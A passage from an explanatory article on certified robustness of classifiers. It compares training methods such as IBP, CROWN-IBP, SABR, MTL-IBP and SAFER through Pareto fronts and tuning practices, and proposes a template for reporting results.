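| IMDB, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

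If the GBM results cover all examples, S-GBT scores lower than GBM in all four rows. By the same calculation, it also scores lower under the genetic attack and PWWS, although the LSTM's deficit under PWWS on IMDB is less than one point.

These results show only how well each model withstood three particular searches, so the lower bound on robust accuracy remains unknown for both GBM and S-GBT.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

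Comparing one setting of each method can mislead even when the attack sets and denominators match, because hyperparameters like κ trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

SAFER reports results for a CNN with different sampling-set sizes K. Clean accuracy was slightly higher at K = 50 than at K = 100, but certified accuracy was lower, so both settings are on the Pareto front. The other three values tested, 20, 250 and 1,000, are not on the front because each does worse on both measures than one of these two.

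Kaulen and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers. They tested ordinary IBP training and three later methods:

- CROWN-IBP combines interval bounds with tighter linear bounds during training.
- SABR computes interval bounds for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the full box.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the interval-bound loss and the loss on an adversarial example.

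An automated search tried 300 combinations of settings for each benchmark, in three runs of 100, adjusting learning rates, training schedules and loss weights together. Fast incomplete certifiers estimated certified accuracy during the search. A complete verifier then tested a selection of the best settings, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

No method was best in every setting. When the attacker could make only small changes, SABR generally did best at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached the highest certified accuracy. For larger changes on CIFAR-10, each of the four methods gave some of the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, and the differences between them were modest. In that setting, ordinary IBP, published in 2018, was among the best methods for users who value clean accuracy.

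Much of the older methods' apparent weakness came from poor tuning. With better settings, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over the best published results for small input changes on CIFAR-10. A new method can therefore seem better than the baseline because its developers tuned it more carefully.

Papers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, to match earlier papers. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, every front became worse. Some settings do well on a particular test set by chance, and picking the best of many settings favours them.

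#### What carries over to text

Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other datasets or for attackers who do more than shift each pixel by a limited amount. Their ranking of methods is therefore weak evidence about word substitutions. Text models can also adjust their word vectors to narrow the boxes, and Jia and colleagues certify with interval bounds rather than the stronger verifier that SABR and MTL-IBP were designed for.

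Kaulen and colleagues found that gradually shifting from the ordinary loss to the certified loss was crucial for the best results with IBP and CROWN-IBP. This seems to differ from Jia and colleagues' text experiments, where a gradual shift did slightly worse than a fixed weight, though the differences were small.

Any method with a setting like κ or K can look better or worse in a comparison depending on the value chosen, and any search over settings can overfit the examples used for evaluation. Jia and colleagues avoided this overfitting by comparing their settings on development reviews. Ye and colleagues don't say which reviews they used to choose K = 100, the value with the highest certified accuracy in their table.

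A full comparison might take less computing time for text than for images. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for small changes on CIFAR-10. A limit of 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and gave the same front. Jia and colleagues' certifier needs only seconds, so training the models would take nearly all of the time.

### A template for reporting a result

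The following table lists what a new paper should report, with two published results filled in as examples:

| Item | Jia and colleagues, CNN on IMDB | Ye and colleagues, SAFER with a CNN on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted replacements | up to 8 neighbours, language-model filter | all words with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Words that may change | any number | any number |
| Test examples | 1,000, random | 1,250, random |
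| Clean accuracy of the certified model | 81% | 88.09% |
| Attack accuracy | 75.0%, genetic attack | not reported |
| Certified accuracy, all test examples | 74.2% | 81.16% |
| Guarantee | deterministic | statistical, 1% failure probability per review |
| Random variants per certificate | none | 5,000 |
| Estimated quantities and their bounds | none | class probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality |
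| Settings compared | κ from 0.01 to 1, on development reviews | K from 20 to 1,000, choice of reviews not stated |
| Training runs | one result reported | one result reported |

Authors should also publish a file that records, for each test example, its position in the dataset, the correct label, the model's prediction and whether that prediction is certified. Later researchers could then test their own models on the same examples and make a paired comparison without retraining the older model.
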